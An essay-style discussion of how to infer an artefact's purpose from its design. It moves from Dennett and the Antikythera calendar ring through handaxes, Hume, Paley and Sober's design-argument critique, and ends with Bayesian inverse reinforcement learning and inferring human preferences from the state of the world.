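Dennett's assumption of good design can make this kind of evidence harder to use. He compares his method with adaptationism in biology, which assumes that the features of organisms are well suited to some purpose. If a bird lays four eggs, the adaptationist asks what would make three too few and five too many, considering food, energy and the chicks' survival. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that biologists can always invent such a story. Dennett agrees that a plausible story is no proof, but says that stories lead to further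 predictions, which may turn out false. When a prediction fails, he advises looking for a factor the story left out that would make four eggs best after all. This often helps biologists learn more about birds, but without a limit on such factors, a good fit no longer favours one purpose over another. Młynarski and colleagues avoid this problem by treating optimality as a hypothesis that data can count against. Elliott Sober raises a more basic objection, that nobody can estimate these likelihoods without independent knowledge of the designer.

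### The reply from psychology and archaeology

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen replied to Dennett in *Optimality vs. Intent* (2008). They consider two claims he might be making, that people do infer an artefact's function from what it does best, or that they should. They reject both and argue that interpreters rely on the designer's intentions. León and Lawler (2019) describe the reply in detail and defend Dennett against it in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*.

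Some of their evidence comes from psychology. In an experiment by Deborah Kelemen, people heard about an object that someone had built to stretch clothes that had shrunk in the wash. The owner then gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants still said that it was for stretching clothes. Other psychologists have found that people do not always go by the maker's intention. If an inventor tries to make a mop by fixing nylon strips to a pole, people do not accept that the result is a mop, because nylon does not soak up water. And when many people adopt a new use, participants tend to favour it over the original one. Vaesen and van Amerongen say they need not decide between these traditions, since even the second treats the designer's intention as important.

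These experiments provide limited evidence about how people infer purpose. Participants in the clothes-stretcher study were told why the inventor had made the object, so they did not have to infer it. Their answers show what people mean when they say that a thing is "for" something, but someone who means the same could still infer an unknown object's purpose from what it does best.

The archaeological example, the Baghdad batteries, is more relevant. These ancient jars have everything needed to work as electric cells, but archaeologists generally doubt that anyone used them that way. For some of the proposed uses, essential components are missing, and for others chemical analysis shows that the expected reaction never took place. The usual view is that the jars held scrolls. Vaesen and van Amerongen conclude that an artefact's ability to do a job is not enough to show that people used it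 for that job.

They also describe someone with a new DVD player who finds the play button without reading the manual. The button may be green, or marked with a triangle or the word "play." The user relies on these signs because she assumes a rational designer put them there to tell her something. So she is thinking about the designer's intentions even when she only wants to know how to use the machine.

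León and Lawler answer that Dennett never meant to describe everything people do. He recommends the part of ordinary interpretation that works well, so evidence that people also think about real designers does not refute him. On their reading, the intentions behind the play button can belong to a *hypothetical designer*, an imagined person who would have had good reasons to make the object as it is, whether or not anyone actually had those reasons.

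León and Lawler suggest that Dennett could call the jars electric cells in some sense, although the people who kept scrolls in them did not know it. León and Lawler also think he was not telling archaeologists how to study what people did. They accept that his idea of function can lead far from how people actually used an object, and call this a genuine point of attack.

They also show that Dennett takes historical context into account elsewhere. In a later book he imagines Martians who examine the 8088 chip from an electronic typewriter. The chip is a complete computer and can do far more than a typewriter needs, but manufacturers used it because it was cheaper than designing a simpler part. Martians who judged the chip by what it could do would get its purpose badly wrong unless they knew the prices.

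This defence makes Dennett's theory of function more consistent but much less useful to an observer of old artefacts. A hypothetical designer gives her only a candidate objective, and she still has to find out how probable it is that the real designer had it. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Dennett's own examples, since he presents the mechanism and the cerce as puzzles that archaeologists and historians solved by this kind of reasoning.

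### Counting the holes in a broken ring

Recent work has made it less clear that the Antikythera mechanism was a good orrery. *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2025) uses a computer model of the gears to examine how manufacturing errors would have affected them. The triangular teeth do little harm in themselves. But if the teeth are too uneven or the wheels too far off centre, the gears jam or lose contact, and in most cases the measured errors exceed what the mechanism could tolerate. Some of these errors may come from two thousand years of corrosion, and the paper calls for better techniques before anyone decides how well the mechanism worked. Even if it did jam, the number of teeth on each wheel would still be evidence of the motions its maker wanted to reproduce.

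The calendar ring on the mechanism's front dial allows a more exact test. Only a piece of the ring survives, with a row of closely spaced holes beneath it that the makers probably used to turn the ring to the right position. If there was one hole for each day of the year, the total would show which calendar the ring followed. The Egyptian civil calendar had 365 days and the lunar calendar 354, and scholars have also considered 360. In 2020 Chris Budiselic and colleagues measured the surviving holes on X-ray images. They favoured the lunar calendar, but their 99 per cent confidence interval for the total ran from 346.8 to 367.2, which includes all three numbers.

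Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, analysed the same measurements with Bayes' rule. The geometry is simple. The curve of a surviving arc gives the radius of the whole circle, and the distance between neighbouring holes then determines how many would fit around it:

number of holes = 2π × radius ÷ spacing

The ring's estimated radius is 77.3 millimetres and the holes are about 1.37 millimetres apart, which gives roughly 355 holes. At the same spacing, a ring of 365 holes would need a radius of 79.5 millimetres. The exact number is hard to determine because the fragment has broken into eight sections, which have shifted slightly, and the makers did not space the holes perfectly.

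Woan and Bayley therefore treat the position and rotation of each section as unknown. They leave out two sections with only one hole each, which leaves 79 holes in six sections. Each section adds three unknowns, two for the position of its centre and one for its rotation. Together with the number of holes, the radius and the sizes of two kinds of error, this makes 22. The model assigns every hole an intended angle:

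angle of hole i = 360° × (i − 1) ÷ number of holes + rotation of its section

Woan and Bayley then assume that each real hole misses its intended place by a random, normally distributed amount, so values that would require large misses have a low likelihood. They first treat all totals as equally probable, then combine this prior with the likelihood and average over the other 21 unknowns to get the probability of each total.

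The holes stray from the circle by about 0.03 millimetres but from even spacing by about 0.13 millimetres. Woan and Bayley suggest that the maker scratched a circle with dividers and rested his punch in the groove, which would have kept the holes on the circle. He would still have had to measure each step along it separately. Ignoring the difference between the two errors makes the uncertainty about the total number of holes about three times as large.

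With all the data, they are 99 per cent sure that the total lies between 351.6 and 358.9, if their assumptions are correct. They also repeat the analysis without two short sections and without the holes next to breaks, which the damage may have moved. They consider this second result slightly more robust. If the total was a whole number, the main probabilities are:

| Holes in the full ring | All data | Without short sections and holes next to breaks |
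|---|---|---|
| 353 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| 354 | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 355 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 356 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| 357 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

### From the number of holes to the calendar

The holes alone do not single out 354, which is less probable than 355 or 356 when all the data are used. Woan and Bayley say they cannot even show that the total was a whole number. But they find that 354 is about 229 times as probable as 360, and vastly more probable than 365. An observer who thought beforehand that only 354, 360 and 365 were possible, and that they were equally likely, would therefore be more than 99 per cent sure of 354.

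The difference between 19 and 99 per cent comes entirely from background information about calendars. A lunar month lasts about 29.53 days, so twelve of them take 354.4 days, and people have long used years of this length. Someone who didn't know this could measure the ring just as well but would have no reason to prefer 354 to 356. The result also depends on the list of candidates. Twelve lunar months are slightly longer than 354 days, so a calendar that keeps pace with the moon sometimes needs a year of 355 days, and a ring with 355 holes might also have been lunar.

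This supports part of Dennett's view. A ring with 354 holes would suit a lunar calendar and would suit the Egyptian one poorly, so how well an artefact suits a task does help to identify its purpose. But Woan and Bayley also had to model where the maker meant to put the holes and how far he missed. The result also concerns only the ring, which would have the same number of holes whether its owner wanted the whole mechanism for teaching, prediction or display.

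### Handaxes and the finished artefact fallacy

The calendar ring was easier to interpret because written history and astronomy supply the candidates. Nothing comparable exists for Acheulean handaxes, stones that early humans such as *Homo erectus* flaked on both faces to make a cutting edge. *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* dates their origin in eastern Africa to about 1.95 million years ago and their possible end to between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found several hundred thousand of them.

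Dennett suggests in a note that people threw handaxes, because they are shaped like frisbees and would have been awkward to hold and chop with. *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) reports that most researchers think they were cutting tools, but some agree that they were missiles, and others think people used them to impress mates or other members of the group. These researchers can handle the objects and make copies to test, yet they still disagree about the purpose.

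Archaeologists also disagree about whether makers intended the shape of their handaxes. Iain Davidson and William Noble use the term "finished artefact fallacy" for the assumption that the form archaeologists find is the form the maker wanted. Davidson applied this criticism to handaxes in *The Finished Artefact Fallacy* (2002). Someone who found only pencil stubs could wrongly conclude that people liked short pencils. A handaxe may be what remained after repeated resharpening. It may also be a *core*, a stone from which someone struck sharp flakes, in which case the flakes were the product. Hawks, in *Why did the ancients make gigantic handaxes?*, similarly warns that a very large handaxe could have served as a supply of flakes or been resharpened repeatedly.

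The way stone breaks can also produce a regular shape without a plan. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, tested this with 59 stones. Moore, an experienced stoneworker, marked every place on a stone where he could strike off a flake, and a random-number generator chose one. He removed the largest flake he could from that place, then repeated the process. He could aim each blow but could not work towards a shape. Each blow left a core with a new form, so the experiment produced 1,115 cores. Of these, 56 cores, from 26 of the stones, met the definition of a handaxe that archaeologists had used at Olorgesailie, a site in Kenya.

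The experiment's handaxes were crude. On average they were 71 per cent as wide as they were long, compared with 57 per cent for real ones from Olorgesailie, and Moore and Perston say that they do not resemble the refined, symmetrical handaxes of later periods. So the experiment mainly weakens the case for a plan behind early, rough specimens. Finding one of these in a heap of cores is little evidence that its maker intended the shape, because random flaking also produces some. If most of the cores at a site were handaxes, chance would be a less likely explanation, since only 5 per cent were in the experiment. But early toolmakers did not choose their blows at random, and a habitual way of turning the stone might produce the shape more often without anyone aiming for it.

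In *Touching Language Origins Again*, Davidson argues that similar shapes can result from the mechanics of flaking or from learned habits, so repetition does not prove that makers had a form in mind. He finds better evidence in features that neither the material nor the working edge required. By grinding and polishing bone, for example, makers could control almost every part of a projectile point. This is the same test as the Bayes factor for good fit, because a feature is informative when it would be unlikely without the intention. Davidson admits that he has not persuaded all specialists on handaxes. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* argues instead that the makers had a mental template of the finished tool and almost certainly adjusted their plans when a flake came off badly.

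Corbey, Vaesen and colleagues suggest that genes may have partly controlled the form of handaxes. Most archaeologists assume that people learned to make them by copying one another. In experiments, copies typically differ from the original by 3 to 5 per cent, and the errors accumulate. If each copy differed at random by 3 per cent, the typical drift after 100 copies would be about 30 per cent. People made handaxes for roughly 100,000 generations, yet one study found that the handaxes varied less in size than copying error would predict. The argument for genetic control is weaker if people rejected badly proportioned copies, since that would have stopped some errors from accumulating.

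If Corbey and colleagues are right, a toolmaker may have planned the overall shape of a handaxe no more than a bird plans an inherited song. The shape could still be good for cutting, because natural selection would have favoured makers of useful tools. Dennett's method could then identify what handaxes were good for, but he accepts that this would not show whether anyone ever had that purpose in mind.

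## The view that the designer must be known independently

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues that an observer cannot say how strongly an artefact supports a claim about its designer without first learning something about the designer's goals and abilities from another source. He was discussing the claim that living things are evidence of a designer, but his argument also applies to archaeologists studying handaxes, who know little about what the makers wanted beyond what they can infer from the handaxes.

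The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* divides such arguments into two steps. The first is to infer a designer from some feature of nature, and the second is to identify that designer as God. The first step is a problem about evidence, whatever one thinks about religion. It is an extreme version of the problem an archaeologist faces, because the observer has no other information about the designer and does not know whether there was one.

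### Hume on houses, ships and worlds

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death, the character Cleanthes compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller ones. He argues that the parts of nature fit together as the parts of human inventions do, and that similar effects have similar causes, so the world probably has a maker with something like a human mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* quotes the passage.

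The sceptic Philo replies that such inferences rely on experience. We are certain that a house had a builder because we have seen that builders make houses. But we have seen only one world and have never seen anyone make one. The less the world resembles a house, the less we can infer about its origin from our experience of houses.

Philo also argues that, even if the comparison were sound, a single finished product would fit many accounts of how it was made. Many people work together on a house or a ship, so several deities might have made the world. Someone who admires a ship may think its carpenter a genius, then discover "a stupid mechanic" who copied a design that others had improved over centuries of trial and error. The world might also be a beginner's first attempt, or the latest in a long series of failures.

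Hume had already discussed ordinary artefacts in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Someone who comes across a half-finished building, with bricks, mortar and tools lying around it, can infer that the builders will return and finish it because she knows how people usually behave. If the building were her only evidence about human beings, she could not predict what they would do next. Similarly, someone who finds a single human footprint on a beach can infer that the other foot also left a print, which has washed away, but only if she knows that people have two feet.

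Hume adds that observers should not credit a cause with more than the effect requires. If a ten-ounce weight rises on one side of a balance, the hidden weight on the other side must be heavier than ten ounces, but nothing shows that it is heavier than a hundred. A painting by the Greek artist Zeuxis shows that he could paint at least that well, but not that he could also carve marble. This is a good rule for someone who has only the artefact, but an observer who also knows which weights were available, or how many Greek painters were also sculptors, can reasonably infer more.

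### Paley's watch as a comparison of likelihoods

William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) begins with a walker who finds a watch on a heath. The walker could suppose that a stone had always been there, but not the watch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paley relies on two signs of design: the watch does something an intelligent agent would value, namely keep time, and it could not do so if its parts were shaped, sized or arranged differently. Paley thinks the walker could infer a watchmaker even if he had never seen anyone make a watch, if the watch sometimes went wrong, or if he could not tell what some of the parts did. He then argues that living things have the same two features to a much greater degree.

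Sober restates this argument in *The Design Argument* (2004) as a comparison of likelihoods. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, which means the Bayes factor is above 1.

The watch on the heath is strong evidence for a watchmaker, because it is not very surprising that its gears turn a pair of hands at the right speed if a watchmaker made it, but almost incredible if wind and rain threw some pieces of metal together. Hume's complaint about weak analogies does not affect this version of the design argument, because it does not require the universe to resemble a watch overall.

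Comparing the likelihoods of two hypotheses doesn't show how probable either one is. Sober gives the example of noises in an attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, one would expect to hear noises, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood. But hardly anyone would believe it, because its prior probability is so low.

The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. Richard Dawkins illustrates this with a computer program that has to produce the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters counting spaces. If the program picks each character at random from 27 possibilities and starts afresh every time, its chance of success on any attempt is:

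(1 ÷ 27)²⁸ ≈ 1 in 10⁴⁰

A second program copies its latest line with occasional errors and keeps whichever copy is closest to the target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a run that reached the target after 43 generations, in about half an hour. The program shows that an undirected process which builds on its earlier successes can be far more likely to produce a given result than one that starts again each time. It does not show how probable an eye is, because natural selection has no target to compare its results with. Paley wrote half a century before Darwin described natural selection.

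### What "a designer made it" predicts

Sober's objection concerns the other side of the comparison, the probability of the observation if there was a designer. Suppose the observation is that human eyes have a lens, a retina and a blind spot. A designer who wanted people to see, and who could make lenses, might well have given them eyes like these. A designer who wanted people to find their way by sonar would not, and neither would one who wanted them to see but could work only in stone. The hypothesis that a designer made the eye does not say which kind of designer it was. Its likelihood is therefore an average over the possibilities:

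P(feature | designer) = the sum of P(goals and abilities | designer) × P(feature | those goals and abilities)

To work out this sum, the observer needs some idea of how probable the various goals and abilities are. Philosophers call such extra claims *auxiliary assumptions*, and needing them is not unusual. An astronomer who uses Newton's law of gravity to predict where Mars will be tonight also needs to know where it was last night, how fast it was moving and how massive the Sun is.

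But the astronomer has evidence for these assumptions that does not depend on seeing Mars tonight. Sober requires that assumptions about a designer also have support that does not come from the observation under test or presuppose that the design hypothesis is true.

Without this rule, an observer could make any observation fit the design hypothesis. She could assume that the designer wanted exactly this eye and was able to make it, and conclude that the likelihood is 1. If people had eyes without a blind spot, she could make the corresponding assumption and get 1 again. Someone who favoured an undirected process could do the same by assuming that conditions on the early Earth made this eye inevitable. Both hypotheses would then have a likelihood of 1, so the evidence could not favour either.

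The watch passes Sober's test. Before he found it, the walker already knew that people want to tell the time, or at least that they make small metal mechanisms for many purposes. He does not need to know who made the watch or exactly why. Archaeologists can often recognise an object as a tool without knowing what it was for, because they know a good deal about how people shape materials. In Sober's view, the important difference between the watch and the eye is that the walker has no comparable knowledge of a designer of eyes.

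Sober applies the same standard to the opponents of design. Stephen Jay Gould used the panda's thumb as evidence against an intelligent designer. The thumb is an enlarged wrist bone that pandas use to strip bamboo, and Gould thought a sensible engineer would have done better. Sober replies that this assumes the designer wanted pandas to strip bamboo efficiently. If nobody knows what the designer would have wanted, the argument against design from a clumsy thumb is no stronger than the argument for design from an elegant eye.

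### How the assumed goal changes the result

A calculation shows how much depends on the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a designer who wants a certain feature produces it with probability 0.8, and a designer who does not want it never does. An undirected process produces it with probability 0.05. If there is a 0.9 chance that the designer would want the feature, then:

P(feature | designer) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

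If a feature has a probability of 0.72 given design and 0.05 otherwise, the Bayes factor is about 14 in favour of design. But if the chance that the designer would want the feature is only 0.01, the first probability falls to 0.008, and the feature counts against design by a factor of about 6.

| Chance that the designer wants the feature | P(feature given a designer) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
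| 0.9 | 0.72 | 14.4 for design |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 8 for design |
| 0.0625 | 0.05 | 1, so no evidence either way |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 6.25 against design |

Assumptions about the designer's ability matter in the same way. If a designer who wants the feature can produce it only one time in ten, the likelihood in the first row falls from 0.72 to 0.09, and the Bayes factor falls from 14.4 to 1.8.

The observer need not know the designer's goals precisely. In this example, the feature favours design as long as the chance that the designer wants it is above 6.25 per cent. If an undirected process produced the feature only once in a million cases, that threshold would fall to about one in 800,000, and someone with a very rough idea of the designer could reach a firm conclusion. Sober's objection is strongest when the observer cannot defend even a rough lower limit on that chance.

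### McGrew's appeal to known agents

The philosopher Lydia McGrew replied to Sober in *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004). She argues that observers don't always need to know a designer's particular motives and abilities, because they can estimate the likelihood from how often known agents produce things of the relevant kind.

McGrew's cases include *irreducible complexity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mousetrap, which stops working if any part is missing, unlike a city, which can lose people, services and buildings one after another and still function. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that natural selection is very unlikely to produce irreducibly complex systems in living cells, since any earlier version that lacked a part would have been useless. People make mousetraps and similar devices fairly often, and McGrew thinks this experience can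 supply a likelihood for design even when nobody knows what a particular designer intended.

Her point about frequencies is correct as a matter of probability. In the example above, the observer multiplied a 0.9 chance that the designer wanted the feature by a 0.8 chance that he succeeded. If the observer had records of 100 designers in similar circumstances and 72 of them had produced the feature, she could have used 0.72 directly, because that frequency already averages over their motives and abilities. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without finding out how each fire would start.

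Perhaps people made every irreducibly complex object whose origin an observer knows. For the likelihood, however, she needs a different frequency, the share of people's products that are irreducibly complex, which may be small. She also needs an estimate for the undirected process, and Behe's estimate is open to dispute. A stone arch collapses if someone removes one of its stones, yet masons build arches one stone at a time, on a timber frame that they later take away. A system can therefore depend on all its present parts even though it developed gradually.

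Sober's supporters can also object that human frequencies apply to human designers. McGrew rejects the claim that data about people are useless for other agents, and the observer does not need to be sure that the unknown designer resembles the known ones. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he does, and has no idea what he would do otherwise. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the likelihood of the feature is at least:

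0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36

That is still about seven times the 0.05 for the undirected process. Even if the chance of resemblance were only 10 per cent, the evidence would favour design, though perhaps by a factor as low as 1.4. If the chance were below about 7 per cent, the evidence might not favour design. But the observer still needs some reason to think that the designer resembles people, beyond the object's looking like something people make. McGrew's method therefore reduces how much independent knowledge the observer needs, but some is still required.

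The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes, in its discussion of recent design arguments, that people can legitimately infer design when they already have strong reason to believe that agents with the necessary abilities exist. Archaeologists have such reason for most of the objects they study. Roman provinces had plenty of metalworkers, so McGrew's approach easily supports the conclusion that someone designed the dodecahedra.

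The overall frequency of a feature is of limited help in finding out what an artefact was for. A frequency of 0.72 could come from a population in which 90 per cent of designers want the feature and 80 per cent of those succeed, or one in which 80 per cent want it and 90 per cent succeed. It could also combine designers who want the feature for different reasons. To infer the objective, an observer needs a separate frequency for each purpose. If she knew how often Roman surveying instruments and gaming pieces had knobs on every corner, she could compare those two explanations for a knobbed object without knowing anything about its individual maker.

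### Whether the artefact can reveal the goal

*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) accepts that the biological design argument fails but rejects Sober's explanation. It argues that his restriction on auxiliary assumptions is too strict because it would also rule out clearly valid kinds of everyday reasoning.

People sometimes seem to learn a goal from the very thing they are trying to explain. Suppose thirty guests leave their shoes in a hall and later find that someone has taken the left shoe from each pair. Even if none of them had ever heard of a person who wanted only left shoes, they would conclude that the thief did. If the thief had not cared which shoe he took from each pair, the chance of thirty left shoes would have been 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Even if the guests had previously put the odds against such a wish at a million to one, they should now think it about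 a thousand times as probable as indifference.

Sober's warning still applies to part of this example. If the thief had taken a jumble of left and right shoes, someone could claim that he had wanted exactly that jumble, and the claim would fit perfectly. But there are 2³⁰ possible combinations. An observer who thinks that the thief wanted one particular combination, and has no reason to favour any of them, must give each a probability of 1 in 2³⁰. The likelihood of the combination that disappeared is then:

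(1 ÷ 2³⁰) × 1 = 1 in 2³⁰

The jumble is just as likely if the thief took shoes at random, so it is no evidence that he wanted it. A set of only left shoes is different because the guests could have singled out that combination before they looked. They know that people distinguish left from right, and they know of collectors, practical jokers and people who have lost a leg.

So an observer can learn a designer's goal from an artefact if she gives the goal a probability she could have defended before seeing the artefact, then revises that probability after examining it. Sober is right that she cannot assume a goal just because it fits. But if his rule also excludes this kind of revision, it is too strict, because an archaeologist who followed it could not discover a purpose that nobody had previously suspected.

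*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* also concludes that the biological design argument can be tested. According to the paper, the argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence and lacks certain theoretical virtues, above all *unification*, the ability to explain many facts with few assumptions. The paper also rejects Sober's criticism of arguments from imperfection, such as Gould's.

Unification is a practical test for explanations of artefacts. Suppose one explanation of the dodecahedra accounts for the holes but needs a separate extra assumption for each of the knobs, the rough inside and the absence of dodecahedra from Italy. If each assumption independently has a one in two chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Needing them therefore lowers the explanation's probability by a factor of eight relative to one that predicts the same features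 equally well without them.

Arguments from imperfection are also easier to defend for human artefacts than for pandas. John Fitchen had good reason to argue that medieval builders would not have used the cerce as staging, because he knew they did not want their vaults to collapse.

### When the observer already knows that someone designed it

Sober's objection is about whether there was a designer at all. In most cases, an observer of artefacts already knows there was one, and compares hypotheses such as "the builder wanted a strong bridge" and "the builder wanted a cheap one". These hypotheses state the goal, so she doesn't need an auxiliary assumption about it to work out their likelihoods. She still needs to know about the builder's abilities, materials and costs, which the bridge itself may not reveal. Independent knowledge of what builders generally want affects the priors rather than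 the likelihoods.

Those priors can matter a great deal. In the earlier calculation, a designer who did not want the feature never produced it, so learning that he had made the object would prove that he wanted it. But real designers produce many features that they do not care about. Suppose a designer produces the feature with probability 0.8 if he wants it, and by accident with probability 0.05 if he doesn't. The Bayes factor for wanting it over not wanting it is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16. An observer who began with a 0.9 chance that he wanted it should now be more than 99 per cent sure. If she began with 0.01, she should put the chance at about 14 per cent.

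She can often get such priors without knowing anything about the individual designer. Written records, the remains of workshops and other objects by the same person count as independent evidence. Sober's rule lets her use what she learns about a builder from his first bridge to interpret his second. Dennett's method of looking for what an artefact does best can suggest possible purposes, which she can then weigh against this evidence.

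An archaeologist studying handaxes has little independent evidence of what their makers wanted. One specimen can help to interpret another, but if the makers regularly produced a shape they did not want, comparing specimens will not reveal it. Cut marks on animal bones at the same site are more useful because they show that someone there was cutting meat. This makes it more plausible that the makers wanted a cutting edge, but it does not show whether they wanted the edge of the handaxe or of the flakes struck from it.

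## The view that the answer is a probability over many objectives

An archaeologist who cannot tell whether toolmakers wanted a handaxe or the flakes struck from it can give each objective a probability and plan for both. Even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the flakes were the product, she has good reason to keep the ones she excavates, because she can discard them later but cannot recover them once they are gone.

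Researchers in machine learning have worked out this approach in detail so that machines can infer what people want and act on it. They write down assumptions about how a person chooses, use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior over objectives, and, at least in principle, base decisions on the whole posterior. Sober would ask what independent evidence supports the assumptions, since the calculation only shows what follows if they are true.

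### Learning a reward from someone's actions

The bridge builder made a single choice between stone and timber, but most activities involve a series of choices, each of which affects the next. A *Markov decision process* is a standard way to describe such a series. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, which depends only on the current state and action. A *reward function* gives each state a score, and the agent tries to collect the highest total over time, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight. The reward function is an objective like the bridge builder's, except that it scores the states an agent passes through rather than a finished design.

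In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the process, sees the actions and must work out the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal and gives algorithms for finding one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues that the evidence is usually too weak to support a single answer. In its example, an agent keeps returning to one state, where its best action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour. Similarly, someone who goes to a railway station every morning might love trains, or might work in one of two towns on the line.

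To calculate the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir use Q*(state, action), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The better an action is by this measure, the more likely the agent is to choose it:

P(reward function | actions) = exp(α × sum of Q* over the observed actions) × P(reward function) ÷ Z′

The number α represents the agent's reliability, like β for the bridge builder, and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, rather than exploring, and that it follows the same rule throughout. The second assumption lets the observer treat the actions as independent given the reward function and multiply their likelihoods.

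Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood of each action as the Boltzmann formula, with Q* as the score and the available actions as the options. The formula divides by a sum over all the actions, and this sum changes with the reward function. An observer who treated the sum as a constant could make a reward function look more probable by adding a point to the reward in every state, even though the agent would behave the same way.

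A posterior can be useful even if it leaves the objective uncertain. Suppose the observer gives a probability of one third to each of the traveller's three possible objectives, and all three predict his trips equally well. The probabilities will stay equal however many mornings she watches him. But she can still rule out objectives that would have kept him at home and predict where he will be tomorrow.

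Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. If most states probably have little reward, the prior can favour values near zero. If the agent is probably heading for a few goals, the prior can favour rewards that are either very high or very low. For a computer game in which a character looks for treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the character has the treasure.

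They also show that, if the agent's behaviour is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that favours values near zero. A method without an explicit prior can therefore be equivalent to using one.

Since nobody can list every reward function, Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk to sample them. At each step, a program proposes a small change to the current reward function. It accepts the change if the new function is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Over enough steps, the time the program spends on each function is roughly proportional to that function's probability. The program doesn't need to calculate Z′, because it cancels in the ratio.

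They tested this on simulated agents in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, and their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. In a world with 16 states, the sampled rewards also closely resembled the range of rewards that had produced the same behaviour. The agents were only approximately optimal, but the observer fully understood their world, so the tests do not show how well the method would work on people.

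### Learning a reward from one state of the world

An archaeologist usually has only the result of someone's actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) applies inverse reinforcement learning to this situation. In its example, a robot enters a room where a person called Alice has been moving about. The robot's instructions are to go to a purple door, and they don't mention the vase in its way. Alice could easily have broken the vase, but it is intact, which is some evidence that she wanted to keep it.

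To find the likelihood of the observed state, the method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

P(observed state | reward function) = the sum of P(past | reward function) over every past that ends in that state

A past is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice would choose the action and the probability that the action would lead to the next state.

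Suppose Alice can cross a room by either of two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and if she does care, she always takes the safe one. An intact vase is therefore twice as likely after one crossing if she cares, and 32 times as likely after five, because if she didn't care she would have had to choose the safe route five times by luck. An observer can draw this inference without seeing any of the crossings, but must know roughly how many there were and what would have happened on each route.

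Shah and colleagues' program starts with a guess at the reward function and calculates how probable each past would be under it. It then adjusts the function to make the more probable pasts more likely still, and repeats. The result is the single reward function that best explains the observed state, given a prior that favours values near zero.

Shah and colleagues give the program a lot of background information, including how the world works and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases or whether the robot is standing on a carpet. In the main tests they also give it Alice's starting position, and the program assumes how many steps she took. Without the information about how the world works, the program could not separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Archaeologists face the same problem with handaxes, which is why Moore and Perston tested what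 random flaking would produce.

Shah and colleagues tested the program in several small grid worlds. In each, the robot acted on a combination of the inferred reward function and an instruction that usually left something out. They compared this robot with one that followed only the instruction, one that also avoided changing any of the listed features, and one that avoided making other states harder to reach.

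| World | Instruction only | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
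| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy-train world, a train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoided changes broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. Shah and colleagues' program inferred that Alice wanted the train intact. It gave no weight to the train's position, because the train would have moved regardless of what she wanted.

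The apple world has three trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The robot has no instructions, but the program infers that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picks more.

In the battery world, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Two spare batteries were there at the start, and now one is left and the train is still running. The full instruction mentions the train and the purple door, while the incomplete one mentions only the door. The program infers that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either wish would explain why one is missing. The mistake does no harm here, because the robot puts the remaining battery in the train. But in a world without a train, a robot that acted on the same reward function might get rid of people's batteries.

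The program fails in the last world because Alice's shortest route never took her near the vase, so the vase was equally likely to stay intact whether or not she cared about it. Similarly, a stone bridge is no evidence that its builder preferred stone if stone was the only material available. The program gives broken vases a weight close to zero, so the robot walks through the vase on its way to the door.

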